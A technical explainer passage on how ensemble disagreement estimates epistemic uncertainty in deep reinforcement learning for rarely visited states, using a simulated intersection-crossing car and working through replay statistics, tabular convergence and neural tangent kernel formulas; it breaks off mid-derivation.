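# Epistemic uncertainty in reinforcement learning for rarely visited states, and its use in detecting edge cases

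## How an agent learns, and what it can be uncertain about

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible. During training, it may encounter some situations millions of times and others only a handful of times. To find where an agent has learned too little, researchers try to measure its *epistemic uncertainty*, the uncertainty that more data or training would reduce. They usually train several neural networks separately and measure how much their predictions for the same situation differ. After training, the predictions often still differ widely for situations the agent rarely encountered. If this holds generally, engineers could use these differences to find weak spots in a trained agent and gaps in its training data.

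### A car at an intersection

Consider a simulated self-driving car that has to cross an intersection, much like the one in *Reinforcement Learning with Uncertainty Estimation for Tactical Decision-Making in Intersections* (Hoel, Tram and Sjöberg, 2020). Four times a second, the agent driving the car receives a description of the scene, called the *state*, which consists of the car's speed, its distance to the crossing point, and the position and speed of the other cars. The agent then picks an *action*, such as "go" or "give way". The simulator advances the scene and returns a new state and a number, the *reward*, which is +1 for reaching the far side and −1 for a collision. An *episode* is one attempt, from the start until the car reaches the far side or crashes. Other cars normally drive at 8 to 12 metres per second. Suppose that in one training episode out of 5,000, a car comes through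 at 20 metres per second.

A *policy* is a rule that assigns an action to every state. The agent looks for the policy with the highest *return*, which is the sum of future rewards, each multiplied by a discount factor γ (for example 0.99) for every step of delay, so that later rewards count slightly less. To compare the actions available in a state, the agent estimates a *Q-value* for each one, the return it can expect if it takes that action and then acts as well as possible. If "go" has a Q-value of 0.9 and "give way" has 0.7, the agent goes.

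A table could hold all the Q-values for a small problem. Here, speeds and distances vary continuously, so a neural network replaces the table. It takes the state as input and outputs one Q-value per action. All states share the network's weights, so a correction for one state also shifts the values of others.

### Deep Q-learning, step by step

In *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues (2013) trained such a network to play video games from screen pixels. Their procedure, deep Q-learning, repeats five steps.

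1. The agent acts. Mostly it takes the action with the highest Q-value, and now and then a random one, so that it keeps trying things.
2. It stores the experience (state, action, reward, next state) in a *replay buffer*. The buffer holds a fixed number of experiences, and new ones overwrite the oldest.
3. It draws a small random batch from the buffer, typically 32 experiences.
4. For each experience in the batch it computes a *temporal-difference target*, the reward just received plus the agent's own discounted estimate of what follows: *y* = *r* + γ max Q(next state, any action). If the episode ended there, the target is just the reward.
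5. It changes the network's weights a little, so that the Q-value of the stored action moves towards the target. This change is one *update*.

Suppose the car is halfway across, the reward for this step is 0, and the best Q-value in the next state is 0.95. The target is then 0.99 × 0.95, or about 0.94. If the network's current estimate is 0.80, the update raises it. The 0.95 is also an estimate from the network, so the network learns partly from its own estimates.

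### Why some states get so few updates

The agent samples uniformly from the buffer, so every stored experience has the same chance of entering a batch. A situation therefore receives updates roughly in proportion to how often the agent has been in it. If all episodes are about equally long, one experience in 5,000 comes from an episode with a speeding driver, and about one batch in 156 contains such an experience. With 40 decisions per episode, a buffer of 500,000 experiences covers 12,500 episodes, of which two or three contain a speeding driver.

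Replay softens this somewhat. *Prioritized Experience Replay* (2015) lists among its benefits that a rare experience is used for more than one update. In the example, with one batch per step, each experience enters about 32 batches before the buffer overwrites it. But common experiences are reused just as often, so the ratio of rare to common experiences in the updates does not change.

Fernandes, Kaushik and colleagues (2025), in *Momentum Boosted Episodic Memory for Improving Learning in Long-Tailed RL Environments*, give autonomous driving as an example of a setting where a few experiences are frequent and most are rare. *"Curse of rarity" for autonomous vehicles* (2022) identifies the rarity of safety-critical events and the variety of driving situations as the root of the safety problem.

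The agent's own behaviour adds to the imbalance, because it produces the training data. Mnih and colleagues give the example of an agent whose best action is currently to move left, so samples from the left-hand side dominate its training. If the best action switches to moving right, samples from the right-hand side dominate instead. At the intersection, a beginner constantly pulls out in front of other cars and fills the buffer with near-collisions, which become scarce once it learns to wait. So a state can be rare because the world seldom produces it, like the speeding driver, or because the policy has learned to avoid it. Only the second kind gets rarer as the agent improves.

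In *Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear*, Lipton, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues (2016) found that deep Q-networks on toy problems kept returning to catastrophes they had earlier learned to avoid. Once a good policy avoids catastrophes, experiences of them drop out of the buffer. Even if the buffer kept everything, they would eventually shrink to a vanishing share of it. The network then gets almost no further corrections for those states, while updates for other states keep changing the shared weights. A tabular agent does not forget in this way, because it stores the values for each state separately.

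Saxena and Scheinker (2026), in *Diversity-Aware Experience Replay via Statistical Leverage Scores*, measured the effect of this imbalance on a toy map of square cells, where they could compute the true Q-values exactly. They trained small networks on a fixed store of 40,000 experiences, 95% of them from a main room and 5% from a corridor and an annex. Under uniform sampling, the typical (root-mean-square) error of the Q-values was 0.31 in the main room and 3.33 in the rare region. Some of that gap surely comes from the map, because the goal is in the main room and values have to propagate a long way to reach the annex. But when Saxena and Scheinker drew half of the training samples from the rare region, the error there fell to 1.06, while the main room's rose to 0.72. Because the stored data were the same, these changes came from how often the network trained on each part. An agent in use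 has no true Q-values to measure its error against, so it needs some estimate of its own uncertainty.

### Two kinds of uncertainty

Clements, Robaglia and colleagues (2019), in *Estimating Risk and Uncertainty in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, use coins to explain the two kinds of uncertainty that such an estimate has to separate. The next flip of a fair coin is unpredictable, however many flips one has seen. That uncertainty is *aleatoric*, meaning that it comes from chance in the environment and more data would not reduce it. If a coin always lands on the same side but one doesn't know which, the first flip is just as unpredictable, but the uncertainty is epistemic and a single flip removes it.

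*Ensemble Quantile Networks* (Hoel, Wolff and Laine, 2021) gives a driving example of each kind of uncertainty. A blocked view creates aleatoric uncertainty, because a car may or may not emerge from behind the obstacle. An agent trained only on normal traffic has epistemic uncertainty when it faces a speeding driver. Strictly, the speeding driver involves both kinds, since chance determines whether one appears in a given episode. With enough examples, the agent could learn the value of "go" when a car is approaching at 20 metres per second.

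Lockwood and Si (2022) point out in *A Review of Uncertainty for Deep Reinforcement Learning* that the line between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty is not fixed. A richer description of the state can make apparently random outcomes learnable. If the car has a camera that sees round the corner, much of the aleatoric uncertainty at the blocked view disappears. Lockwood and Si also warn that longer training does not always reduce epistemic uncertainty, because deep Q-networks forget.

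### Ensembles, and how to split their variance

An *ensemble* is a set of networks trained separately on the same task, each from its own random starting weights. Their predictions should be similar where the data is sufficient to determine the answer, but can differ where it is not. The spread of their predictions, called *ensemble disagreement*, therefore serves as the estimate of epistemic uncertainty.

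To make the spread more informative, researchers often add *bootstrap resampling*, which gives each member a different random part of the data. Hoel and colleagues' 2020 study used ten members, and each new experience had a 50% chance of entering each member's buffer. An experience that occurs ten thousand times reaches every member about equally often, while one that occurs twice never reaches about a quarter of them. (Learning from temporal-difference targets is also called "bootstrapping", but it is unrelated.) The study also added a fixed random network, called a *randomized prior function*, to each member, which keeps the members' estimates different until data makes them agree.

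A plain Q-value is an average, and an average of 0.2 could mean a reliable 0.2 or a mixture of smooth crossings and crashes. *Distributional* reinforcement learning therefore trains the network to predict the whole distribution of returns, commonly as a series of quantiles (the value below which 10% of returns fall, then 20%, and so on). With an ensemble of such networks, it becomes possible to estimate both kinds of uncertainty at once. In the revised version of their paper, Clements and colleagues write *y<sub>i</sub>* for the value that a network with weights θ predicts for quantile *i*, and split the total variance like this:

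$$\mathrm{Var}_{\theta,i}(y_i) \;=\; \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_i\big[\mathrm{Var}_\theta(y_i)\big]}_{\text{epistemic}} \;+\; \underbrace{\mathrm{Var}_i\big(\mathbb{E}_\theta[y_i]\big)}_{\text{aleatoric}}$$

The epistemic part is the variance of the networks' predictions for each quantile, averaged over the quantiles. The aleatoric part is the variance of the single distribution formed by averaging the networks' predictions. As the amount of data goes from none to unlimited, the variance goes from entirely epistemic to entirely aleatoric.

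Here is an invented example, with two networks and only two quantiles, a low one and a high one, for the action "go":

| Situation | Network A | Network B | Epistemic | Aleatoric | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speeding driver, rare | 0.2 and 0.8 | −0.6 and 0.4 | 0.10 | 0.16 | 0.26 |
| Blocked view, common | −0.4 and 0.8 | −0.4 and 0.8 | 0 | 0.36 | 0.36 |

For the speeding driver, the two low quantiles (0.2 and −0.6) have a variance of 0.16 and the two high ones (0.8 and 0.4) have a variance of 0.04, for an average of 0.10. The averaged distribution has quantiles of −0.2 and 0.6, with a variance of 0.16. The blocked view has a larger total variance, but none of it is epistemic, so an alarm based on total variance would go off in the wrong place.

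The plain variance of only two networks understates the spread of a larger ensemble. Clements and colleagues correct for this by taking half the average squared difference between the two, which gives 0.20 here instead of 0.10. Hoel, Wolff and Laine measure epistemic uncertainty as the variance of the members' *mean* returns. The means in the example are 0.5 and −0.1, so this variance is 0.09. It would be zero if the two networks agreed on the mean return but disagreed about the risk of a crash, while the formula of Clements and colleagues would still give a positive value.

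Both measures miss errors that all the networks share, because networks that make the same wrong prediction show no variance. For this reason, *Uncertainty Prioritized Experience Replay* (Carrasco-Davis, Lee and colleagues, 2025) adds a term for the distance between the predictions and the learning target.

### Rare, unseen and noisy states

A *rare* state occurs only occasionally in training. An *unseen* state never occurs in training, so the network's output there is extrapolated entirely from other states. A *noisy* state has outcomes that vary by chance, even if it occurs often.

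Rare states and noisy states are easy to confuse because both can produce surprising outcomes. In a standard thought experiment from exploration research, the "noisy TV", an agent that seeks out whatever it predicts badly can get stuck in front of a screen of random images because it mistakes noise for novelty. Carrasco-Davis and colleagues argue that the common practice of choosing experiences for replay by the size of their prediction error has the same weakness. A state can also be both rare and noisy, in which case a few visits may not be enough to tell how much of the surprise comes from each.

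Rare and unseen states are harder to keep separate in the literature. The 2020 intersection study groups together events that "seldom or never occur" in training. Its tests with cars at up to 20 metres per second used speeds that the agent had never met. High uncertainty in those tests is desirable, but it does not establish that uncertainty would also have been high if the agent had met two or three such cars among thousands of ordinary ones. Engineers who search the training data for edge cases need evidence about these rare states.

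### Three claims

In their discussion of the results, Hoel and colleagues make three claims that are worth testing one by one:

- After training, epistemic uncertainty remains high in rare states.
- The cause is a shortage of updates: the agent seldom uses these states to train the networks, so the networks never come to agree there.
- The remaining uncertainty is useful as a flag, both for finding edge cases in the training data (rare states in which the agent's decision may be unreliable) and for warning that a decision should not be trusted.

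If an agent learns equally well from all examples, the states with the fewest training examples have the highest epistemic uncertainty. Lockwood and Si describe this idealised case in connection with exploration methods that count visits, and it makes the claim about updates almost true by definition. Real networks share weights between states, forget, and learn from targets that are estimates. Any of these could raise or lower disagreement without a change in the number of visits. For instance, Clements and colleagues note that with temporal-difference targets their measure captures uncertainty about the one-step target, not the full return, though they still expect it to pick out less-visited states and actions.

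The flag could also fail even if sparse updates cause high uncertainty in rare states. Suppose a speeding car is approaching, and one network estimates the value of "go" at −0.2 and "give way" at 0.7, while another estimates them at −0.8 and 0.3. The estimates differ considerably, but the agent would give way under either network.

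## Theory: how disagreement shrinks with each update

In a table with a separate entry for every state and action, nothing learned about one state affects another. A table is therefore the simplest case for checking whether a shortage of updates keeps disagreement high.

### One entry in a table

Take the entry for "go" when a car is approaching at 20 metres per second. Each ensemble member has its own table and starts with its own random value for this entry, with variance *s*₀² across members. All members then learn towards the same target *y*, say −1 because the cars would collide. One update closes a fraction α of the gap, where α is the *step size*:

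$$Q \leftarrow Q + \alpha\,(y - Q)$$

The gap after the update is (1 − α) times the gap before it. After *n* updates, a member that started at *Q*₀ has the value

$$Q_n = y + (1-\alpha)^n\,(Q_0 - y)$$

Since *y* is the same for everyone, only the second term varies between members, and the variance is

$$\mathrm{Var}(Q_n) = (1-\alpha)^{2n}\, s_0^2$$

With α = 0.1, about 35% of the starting variance remains after 5 updates, 1.5% after 20, and 0.003% after 50. Disagreement is therefore high in states that have had few updates, at least up to about a dozen.

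The formula does not depend on the target *y*, so members come to agree on a wrong target just as fast as on a right one. Even if the target changes between updates, each update still shrinks the difference between any two members by the factor 1 − α, as long as all members receive the same target. The disagreement does depend on the starting variance, so at an entry with no updates it is whatever the designer set.

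### Noise that passes for ignorance

In practice each member draws its own batches, so at any moment different members are learning from different outcomes of the same noisy state. Suppose each member's target carries its own independent noise with variance *t*². Each update then shrinks the existing variance *V* and adds some new variance:

$$V_{n+1} = (1-\alpha)^2\, V_n + \alpha^2 t^2$$

The variance settles where the two effects balance:

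$$V_\infty = \frac{\alpha^2 t^2}{1-(1-\alpha)^2} = \frac{\alpha\, t^2}{2-\alpha}$$

For α = 0.1, this floor is 5.3% of *t*², and more updates do not lower it. Each new target replaces a tenth of the member's previous estimate, so old outcomes fade and the last few always weigh heavily.

The variance across members has no such floor if each member averages all its targets equally. Each member then uses a step size of 1/*n* at its *n*th update, and the variance after *n* updates is *t*²/*n*. The table compares the cases for *s*₀² = *t*² = 1.

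| Updates | α = 0.1, no noise | α = 0.1, noisy targets | Averaging, noisy targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.349 | 0.383 | 0.200 |
| 20 | 0.015 | 0.067 | 0.050 |
| 50 | 0.00003 | 0.053 | 0.020 |
| 1,000 | 0 | 0.053 | 0.001 |

With a constant step of 0.1, a member's estimate is as noisy as an average over 19 outcomes, however many it has seen. The disagreement is therefore about the same for a noisy state with 50 updates as for one with 5 million. It is also about the same for a perfectly predictable state after 14 updates as for a noisy one after a million, although only the predictable state would benefit from more data. A smaller step lowers the floor, to 0.5% of *t*² for α = 0.01, but then five updates remove only a tenth of the starting variance.

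The floor remains when the whole table is analysed rather than a single entry. Zhang and Xie (2026) proved in *Steady-State Convergence of Stochastic Approximation* that, in constant-step Q-learning on finite problems, the estimates keep fluctuating around a long-run level and the typical size of the fluctuations is proportional to √α. The formula above gives the same scaling, since its square root is roughly *t*√(α/2) for small α. In their simulation, the estimates were still scattered around the true values after 300,000 updates, more widely for larger steps.

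The long-run average was also slightly off the true values. Zhang and Xie show that this bias is of order α when every state has a single best action, and can be as large as order √α when actions tie. All members of an ensemble would share the bias, so it would not show up as disagreement. *Constant Stepsize Q-learning* (2024) splits the squared error into three parts: what remains of the starting error, the long-run bias, and the variance. Disagreement tracks the variance, which falls in proportion to 1/*k* after *k* updates if each member's later estimates are averaged. Comparing the members' averaged values instead of their latest ones could therefore improve the method with little extra computation, although the bias would remain.

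### Randomized prior functions

A table entry keeps its random starting value until the agent visits it. But training a network on common states can change its output for every state, so the initial differences between ensemble members may disappear even where there is no data.

*Randomized Prior Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Osband, Aslanides and Cassirer, 2018) demonstrates this with a tiny regression problem. Small networks were trained on eleven points along a line, all with the value zero except the rightmost. A plain ensemble fitted the points and showed almost no spread anywhere, even far from the data. Bootstrap resampling gave a wide spread on the right, where some members' samples had left out the one non-zero point. The spread on the left was still almost nil, because resampling points that are all zero gives only zeros.

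Their remedy is the randomized prior function, the fixed random network that the intersection study also added to each member:

$$Q_k(s,a) = f_k(s,a) + \beta\, p_k(s,a)$$

Here *f<sub>k</sub>* is the trainable network of member *k*, *p<sub>k</sub>* is the fixed one, and β is the weight on the fixed one. Training adjusts *f<sub>k</sub>* until *f<sub>k</sub>* + β*p<sub>k</sub>* matches the target, so each *f<sub>k</sub>* learns a different function, the target minus its own β*p<sub>k</sub>*.

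In a table, the prior doesn't change the update rule for *Q* = *f* + β*p*. The update to the trainable entry is *f* ← *f* + α(*y* − *f* − β*p*), and adding the constant β*p* to both sides gives the ordinary update for *Q*. The prior's only effect is to add β² times its variance to *s*₀².

A network has more to learn, because the function *p<sub>k</sub>* has its own random shape over all states and *f<sub>k</sub>* has to learn the opposite shape to cancel it. Even if *f<sub>k</sub>* cancels *p<sub>k</sub>* in ordinary traffic, there is no particular reason why the cancellation should extend to a car at 20 metres per second. Hoel and colleagues use this mechanism to explain the disagreement in rare states, where the trainable networks get too few updates to cancel their priors.

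How good is the resulting spread as a measure of uncertainty? Osband and colleagues prove that it is exactly right in one case, when the value is a linear function of the inputs and all randomness is Gaussian. Each member must add its own random noise to the observed outcomes, train *f<sub>k</sub>* to the optimum, and pay a penalty for large weights in *f<sub>k</sub>*. The members' predictions are then samples from the Bayesian posterior, the distribution of beliefs that follows from the prior and the data. For a single entry with *n* noisy observations, the posterior variance is

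$$\left(\frac{n}{t^2} + \frac{1}{s_0^2}\right)^{-1}$$

When both variances equal 1, that is 1/(*n* + 1), or 0.17 after 5 observations and 0.02 after 50. These values are close to those in the table's averaging column and very different from those in the constant-step columns. The driving ensemble doesn't meet the conditions of the proof, because it uses bootstrap resampling instead of added noise, its loss has no penalty on the weights, and it takes small steps towards moving targets. Osband and colleagues describe the linear result as a sanity check.

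*Reinforcement Learning, Bit by Bit* (Lu, Van Roy and colleagues, 2021) describes an ensemble closer to the linear recipe. All members train on the same data, with random perturbations that the designer adds to keep them diverse. If each member keeps one fixed perturbation per observation and averages over all of them, the spread falls as 1/*n*. If it draws a new perturbation at every constant-size step, the spread again stops falling at a floor.

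The scale β also affects how long disagreement lasts. When Osband and colleagues varied it on a task of swinging up a pole, small values led the agent to give up early, while the effect of larger values took longer to fade. In the tabular model with α = 0.1, raising β from 1 to 50 adds 37 updates before the prior's contribution shrinks to the same absolute spread. *Tactical Decision-Making in Autonomous Driving by Reinforcement Learning with Uncertainty Estimation* (Hoel, Wolff and Laine, 2020) used β = 50 for a truck on a motorway, and the intersection study used β = 1. These settings are less different than they look, because the truck earns up to 1 at every step and its returns can approach 100, while returns at the intersection are at most 1. Still, whether uncertainty looks high after training depends partly on the choice of β.

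An ensemble's spread does at least respond to data. Another popular uncertainty estimate comes from *dropout*, which switches off random units of a single network and measures how much the output varies. Osband and colleagues prove that, with a fixed dropout rate, the resulting distribution is the same whether the network trains on a dataset once or on many copies of it. The estimated uncertainty is therefore the same after ten identical observations as after ten thousand.

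### How many updates a rare state gets

In the intersection study, where each member stores about half of the experiences, every member draws a batch of 32 at every step and makes one update. (The printed algorithm leaves some doubt about whether a member also updates when it has not stored the new experience. The text of the motorway study by Hoel and colleagues, which uses the same procedure, indicates that it does.)

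Suppose that each member's buffer holds 500,000 experiences and is full. It receives a new one every second step on average, so a stored experience stays for about a million steps. In each of those steps the member makes 32 draws, each with a chance of 1 in 500,000 of picking that experience. The expected number of draws is

$$1{,}000{,}000 \times \frac{32}{500{,}000} = 64$$

That is twice the earlier figure of 32, because with bootstrap resampling the buffer turns over half as fast. The size of the buffer cancels out, because in a larger buffer each experience stays longer but is drawn less often. The average number of draws depends on the batch size, the probability of storing an experience, and the number of updates per step, which *Revisiting Fundamentals of Experience Replay* (Fedus, Ramachandran and colleagues, 2020) calls the *replay ratio*. This ratio is 1 in the intersection study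 and 0.25 in the usual settings for Atari games, where each experience is drawn only 8 times on average.

Draws are random, so individual counts vary around these averages. In a simulation from *Experience Replay with Random Reshuffling* (Fujita, 2025), with a buffer of 20 and batches of 4, some experiences were drawn more than ten times and others never. With an average of 64, the typical deviation is only about 8, so practically every stored experience gets used. The count depends more on when the experience was stored. Training ended after three million steps, and an experience stored 100,000 steps before the end had been drawn only about 6 times. The earliest ones, stored while the buffer was still filling, were drawn up to about 190 times.

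A state that occurs once in 10,000 steps supplies about 1 in 10,000 draws, so only about one batch in 312 contains it. But three million updates of 32 draws each give every member 96 million draws, about 9,600 of which are of that state.

Even a state in the speeding-driver encounter gets hundreds of updates. The encounter occurs in one episode in 5,000, and each episode has 40 steps, so a particular moment of it occurs once in 200,000 steps. The agent meets that moment about 15 times in training, and each ensemble member draws it about 480 times. In a table with α = 0.1 and a shared target, 22 updates remove 99% of the starting variance. For half of the variance to remain after 480 updates, each update would have to close less than 0.1% of the gap between the estimate and the target.

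The tabular model supports the direction of the effect in Hoel and colleagues' explanation, but does not clearly account for its size. A rare state often receives enough updates to shrink disagreement in a table, and its small share of all updates makes no difference there because the other 99.99% change other entries. The share can matter in a network, where all updates change the same weights and the effect of one draw may be gone before the next. The sparse-update explanation works only if something like this makes each draw much weaker than in a table.

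### Visits, draws and the effect of a draw

"Few updates" can mean that the agent has seldom been in the state, that the batches seldom include it, or that including it barely changes the prediction. People often confuse these problems, but they require different remedies.

An agent that has visited a situation only once has little information about it, however often it replays that visit. Suppose the agent made one crossing, which went well by luck. After 64 draws of that experience at α = 0.1, about a millionth of the starting variance is left among the ensemble members that have stored it. Their estimates are now almost identical, but replay has added no evidence about how the next attempt would go.

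Bootstrap resampling partly guards against this. If each member stores each visit with probability 0.5, about half of the members miss any given visit. Members that have stored no visits to an entry keep their starting values for it, however often the others replay theirs. After *v* visits, the expected share of members without any example is 1/2<sup>*v*</sup>. With ten members, there is a 92% chance that all of them have at least one example after seven visits. After 15 visits, every member would almost certainly have an example of the speeding driver, so missing data could no longer explain a disagreement about it.

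If outcomes vary, resampling continues to help after that. When each member averages over a random half of *v* outcomes, the variance between the members' averages is about *t*²/*v*, which is also the standard estimate of how uncertain an average of *v* outcomes is. Bootstrap resampling can thus make disagreement depend on visits instead of draws, but the calculation assumes that members average their data. A constant step adds the noise floor to this variance.

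When experiences have rarely been drawn from the replay buffer, the buffer holds information that training has barely used. More training or a different way of choosing experiences would fix this. *Prioritized Experience Replay* gives an extreme example with a tabular agent, where only one stored experience includes a reward. Choosing experiences uniformly needed orders of magnitude more updates than choosing the most useful one each time.

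The *effect* of a draw can be small for several reasons. The step size may be low. The optimiser averages the batch, so one rare experience is averaged with 31 ordinary ones. Some implementations also cap the error. *Prioritized Experience Replay* clips it to between −1 and 1 for its Atari agents, so a prediction that is off by 10 moves no more than one that is off by 1. The cap in the intersection study is 10, which is too high to matter for returns of about 1. That study's learning rate of 0.0005 is not the α of the table, because it applies to weights rather than to Q-values, and the optimiser rescales each change.

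Drawing an experience more often can substitute for giving each draw a larger effect. *An Equivalence between Loss Functions and Non-Uniform Sampling in Experience Replay* (Fujimoto, Meger and Precup, 2020) shows that for any loss with non-uniform sampling, another loss with uniform sampling has the same expected gradient. In the simplest case, drawing an experience twice as often has the same average effect as doubling its weight in the loss. In the table, two updates with α = 0.1 leave 81% of the gap and one with α = 0.2 leaves 80%. However, the noise floor for α = 0.2 is 11% of *t*², about twice as high as for α = 0.1.

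Prioritised replay draws surprising experiences more often, then scales down their gradients to correct for the distortion. With the full correction, the expected gradient is the same as under uniform replay. A rare experience can therefore be drawn far more often without increasing its average contribution to the weight updates. Changing how stored experiences are drawn or weighted cannot replace new visits to a state, because it produces no new outcomes.

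### What is proved for finite problems

For problems with finitely many states and actions, the link between visits and uncertainty is a theorem. Jin, Bubeck and colleagues (2018), in *Is Q-learning Provably Efficient?*, studied tasks that last *H* steps, with a reward between 0 and 1 at each. Their agent counts how often it has taken each action in each state at each step of the task. After *n* visits it adds a bonus to the learning target:

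$$b_n = c\,\sqrt{\frac{H^3\,\iota}{n}}$$

Here *c* is a constant and ι is a logarithmic factor. The bonus is the half-width of a confidence interval, a range that contains the true value with high probability. It raises the values of rarely tried actions above their current estimates, so the agent tries them. An entry with 100 visits has an interval 100 times as wide as one with a million. If the outcomes are noisy, an ensemble with a constant step of 0.1 would show almost the same disagreement for both.

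Jin and colleagues avoid the noise floor by letting the step size fall with the visit count, as (*H* + 1)/(*H* + *n*). A step size of 1/*n*, which gives the plain average, would put too much weight on early targets, which the agent computed when its estimates of later states were still poor. Their rule favours recent targets, but under the independent-noise model the variance still falls as 1/*n*, at roughly *H*/2 times the variance of the plain average.

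The guarantee bounds *regret*, the total reward lost during learning compared with the best policy. With *S* states, *A* actions and *T* total steps, regret grows no faster than √(*H*⁴*SAT*), up to logarithmic factors. A refined bonus that also uses the observed variance of the next state's value improves this to √(*H*³*SAT*). So even in a table, the count and this variance together measure uncertainty better than the count alone. If two states have been visited equally often, the one with more predictable consequences should have a narrower interval.

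Exploration bonuses based on visit counts can also work poorly. Osband and colleagues gave a deep Q-network the true visit counts and a bonus proportional to 1/√*n*, then tested it on a family of problems where only one long sequence of moves earns the reward. It did much worse than their ensemble with prior functions at every bonus size they tried. They suspect that such bonuses carry uncertainty inefficiently across many time steps. If so, the problem is how the agent combines the counts rather than the counts themselves.

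Until recently, there was much less theory for ensembles. *Quantile of Means* (Cassel and Rosenberg, 2026) closed part of the gap with an ensemble that needs no count-based bonus. For every state, action and step, the algorithm keeps *B* separate sets of experiences and adds each new experience to the smallest set. Each set gives its own estimate of the total future loss, which the algorithm minimises instead of maximising rewards. The algorithm uses a low estimate, at the 1/65 quantile of the *B* estimates, so that actions look somewhat better than they probably are.

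The proof has two halves. Each set divides its total by its size plus one, which pulls the estimate down a little. A known inequality then guarantees that each estimate has at least a 1-in-13 chance of lying below the true mean, for any distribution of non-negative losses. With enough independent sets, at least 1 in 65 will almost certainly do so, and the chosen quantile is then no higher than the truth. In the other direction, the quantile falls short of the truth by at most

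$$1.7\sqrt{\frac{\sigma^2 B}{n}} + \frac{9RB}{n}$$

where *n* is the total number of observations, σ² is their variance and *R* is the largest possible loss. The main term shrinks as 1/√*n*, like the bonus of Jin and colleagues, although the algorithm never computes a bonus. It does keep track of the size of each set, to fill them evenly and to take averages. The resulting regret matches the best possible rate up to logarithmic factors.

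This is good evidence that an ensemble can replace visit counts, but weaker evidence for using the *variance* of an ensemble like the one at the intersection to measure uncertainty. The required number of sets is 26 times a logarithm, or about 620 for a problem with 100 states, 6 actions, 40 steps and 10,000 episodes at a 5% risk of failure. The driving study used ten networks. Each experience goes to exactly one set, whereas any two of the driving networks share about half of their stored data. The algorithm also recomputes its estimates from all the data before every episode, so it has no constant-step floor.

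The difference is clearest at a state the agent has never visited, where all *B* sets are empty. Each set then gives an immediate loss of zero and no future loss, so the members agree perfectly. Their low estimate leads the agent to explore the state, but an alarm based on their variance would not go off. Cassel and Rosenberg leave open whether their approach extends to problems where states share parameters, as in a neural network.

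## Theory: how similar states and later states change the estimate

A neural network shares its weights between states and learns from its own estimates of later states. As a result, the estimates of ensemble members can be similar for a state they have hardly trained on and differ for one the agent has visited thousands of times.

### How far an update reaches

Let *f*(*x*) be a network's prediction for an input *x*, here a state together with an action. An update for another input *x*′ with target *y* changes the weights so that *f*(*x*′) moves towards *y*. If the step size η is small, the same update changes the prediction for *x* by

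$$\Delta f(x) = -\eta\,\Theta(x,x')\,\big(f(x')-y\big), \qquad \Theta(x,x') = \nabla_\theta f(x)\cdot\nabla_\theta f(x')$$

The gradient ∇<sub>θ</sub>*f*(*x*) measures how strongly the prediction for *x* responds to each weight. The *neural tangent kernel*, Θ, is the product of the gradients for two inputs. It is large when both predictions respond to the same weights in the same way, and *Contextual Similarity Distillation* (Zanger, Van der Vaart and colleagues, 2025) interprets it as a measure of similarity between the inputs.

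In a table, the kernel is 1 for an entry with itself and 0 for any two different entries, which reproduces the tabular update rule with α = η. In a network, suppose the kernel is 1 for each input with itself and 0.9 between choosing "go" when a car is approaching at 12 metres per second and choosing "go" when it is approaching at 20. An update that raises the value for the slower car by 0.10 then also raises the value for the faster car by 0.09, although the agent has learned nothing about fast cars.

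In networks of ordinary size, the kernel depends on the random starting weights and changes during training. In the limit of infinitely wide layers, the kernel is a fixed function, and the result of training has an exact formula.

### One visit counts as much as a thousand

Suppose all ensemble members train to convergence on the same inputs *x*₁, …, *x<sub>m</sub>* with the same fixed targets. In the wide limit, a member that starts as the random function *f*₀ ends as

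$$f_\infty(x) = f_0(x) + \sum_i w_i(x)\,\big(y_i - f_0(x_i)\big), \qquad w(x) = \Theta(x,X)\,\Theta(X,X)^{-1}$$

Here *X* stands for all the training inputs together, and *w<sub>i</sub>*(*x*) is the weight that training input *i* has in the prediction for *x*. The targets are the same for every member, so they add nothing to the spread. Only the random starting values differ, and the ensemble variance is

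$$\mathrm{Var}\big(f_\infty(x)\big) = \mathrm{Var}\Big(f_0(x) - \sum_i w_i(x)\, f_0(x_i)\Big)$$

Kobayashi, Vilimelis Aceituno and von Oswald (2022), in *Disentangling the Predictive Variance of Deep Ensembles through the Neural Tangent Kernel*, write this out in terms of a second kernel, the covariance of the starting values. Suitable random priors, similar to the randomized prior functions of Osband and colleagues, make the two kernels equal. The formula then simplifies to

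$$\mathrm{Var}\big(f_\infty(x)\big) = \Theta(x,x) - \Theta(x,X)\,\Theta(X,X)^{-1}\,\Theta(X,x)$$

*Contextual Similarity Distillation* describes the first term as the uncertainty before training and the second as the confidence gained from similar data. If there is one training input and the kernel of every input with itself is 1, the variance at an input with similarity ρ to the training input is 1 − ρ². An unvisited state therefore keeps 75% of its starting variance if its similarity to the trained state is 0.5, but 19% if the similarity is 0.9.

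At the trained state itself, ρ is 1 and the variance is zero. The variance is also zero at every other state in the training data, because a converged network fits its targets exactly. The formula contains no visit counts. A thousand copies of the same experience give the network the same value to fit as one copy does, so one visit reduces the variance to zero, just as a thousand would.

Networks of finite width have extra variance terms because each member has a slightly different kernel. Kobayashi and colleagues show that these terms shrink in proportion to 1/width. In the linearised model they analyse, the extra terms are zero at visited states, like the rest of the variance, because a converged member passes through its targets whatever its kernel.

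With fixed targets, disagreement at a rare state that the agent *has* visited must therefore come from a departure from the ideal case. Training may have stopped before the members converged. Random batches may keep the estimates fluctuating, as they do in a table with a constant step size. Bootstrap resampling may have left the visits out of some members' data, so that the state is still unseen for those members. Or part of the training procedure, such as a penalty on large weights, may prevent the members from fitting their data exactly.

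Allowing for noisy observations makes the formula depend on visit counts again, because it adds the noise variance *t*² to the diagonal of Θ(*X*, *X*) before the inversion. For one state with *n* visits and a starting variance of 1, the variance becomes *t*²/(*n* + *t*²), the same as the posterior variance for a single table entry. Similar states reduce the variance further. Suppose *t*² is 1, the agent has visited the rare state twice, and it already knows the value of a common state with similarity 0.9. The variance at the rare state is then 0.14, compared with 0.33 without the similar state. An ordinary ensemble does not compute this variance unless its designers add the noise and the penalty that the proof by Osband and colleagues requires.

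### A rare state next to a common one

A small example shows what happens when training is unfinished. Take two inputs, the common one with the slower car and the rare one with the speeding driver. The common input makes up 99% of the draws from the replay buffer and the rare one 1%, and their similarity is ρ. If *e*₁ and *e*₂ are a member's errors for the common and the rare input, then small training steps change them as follows:

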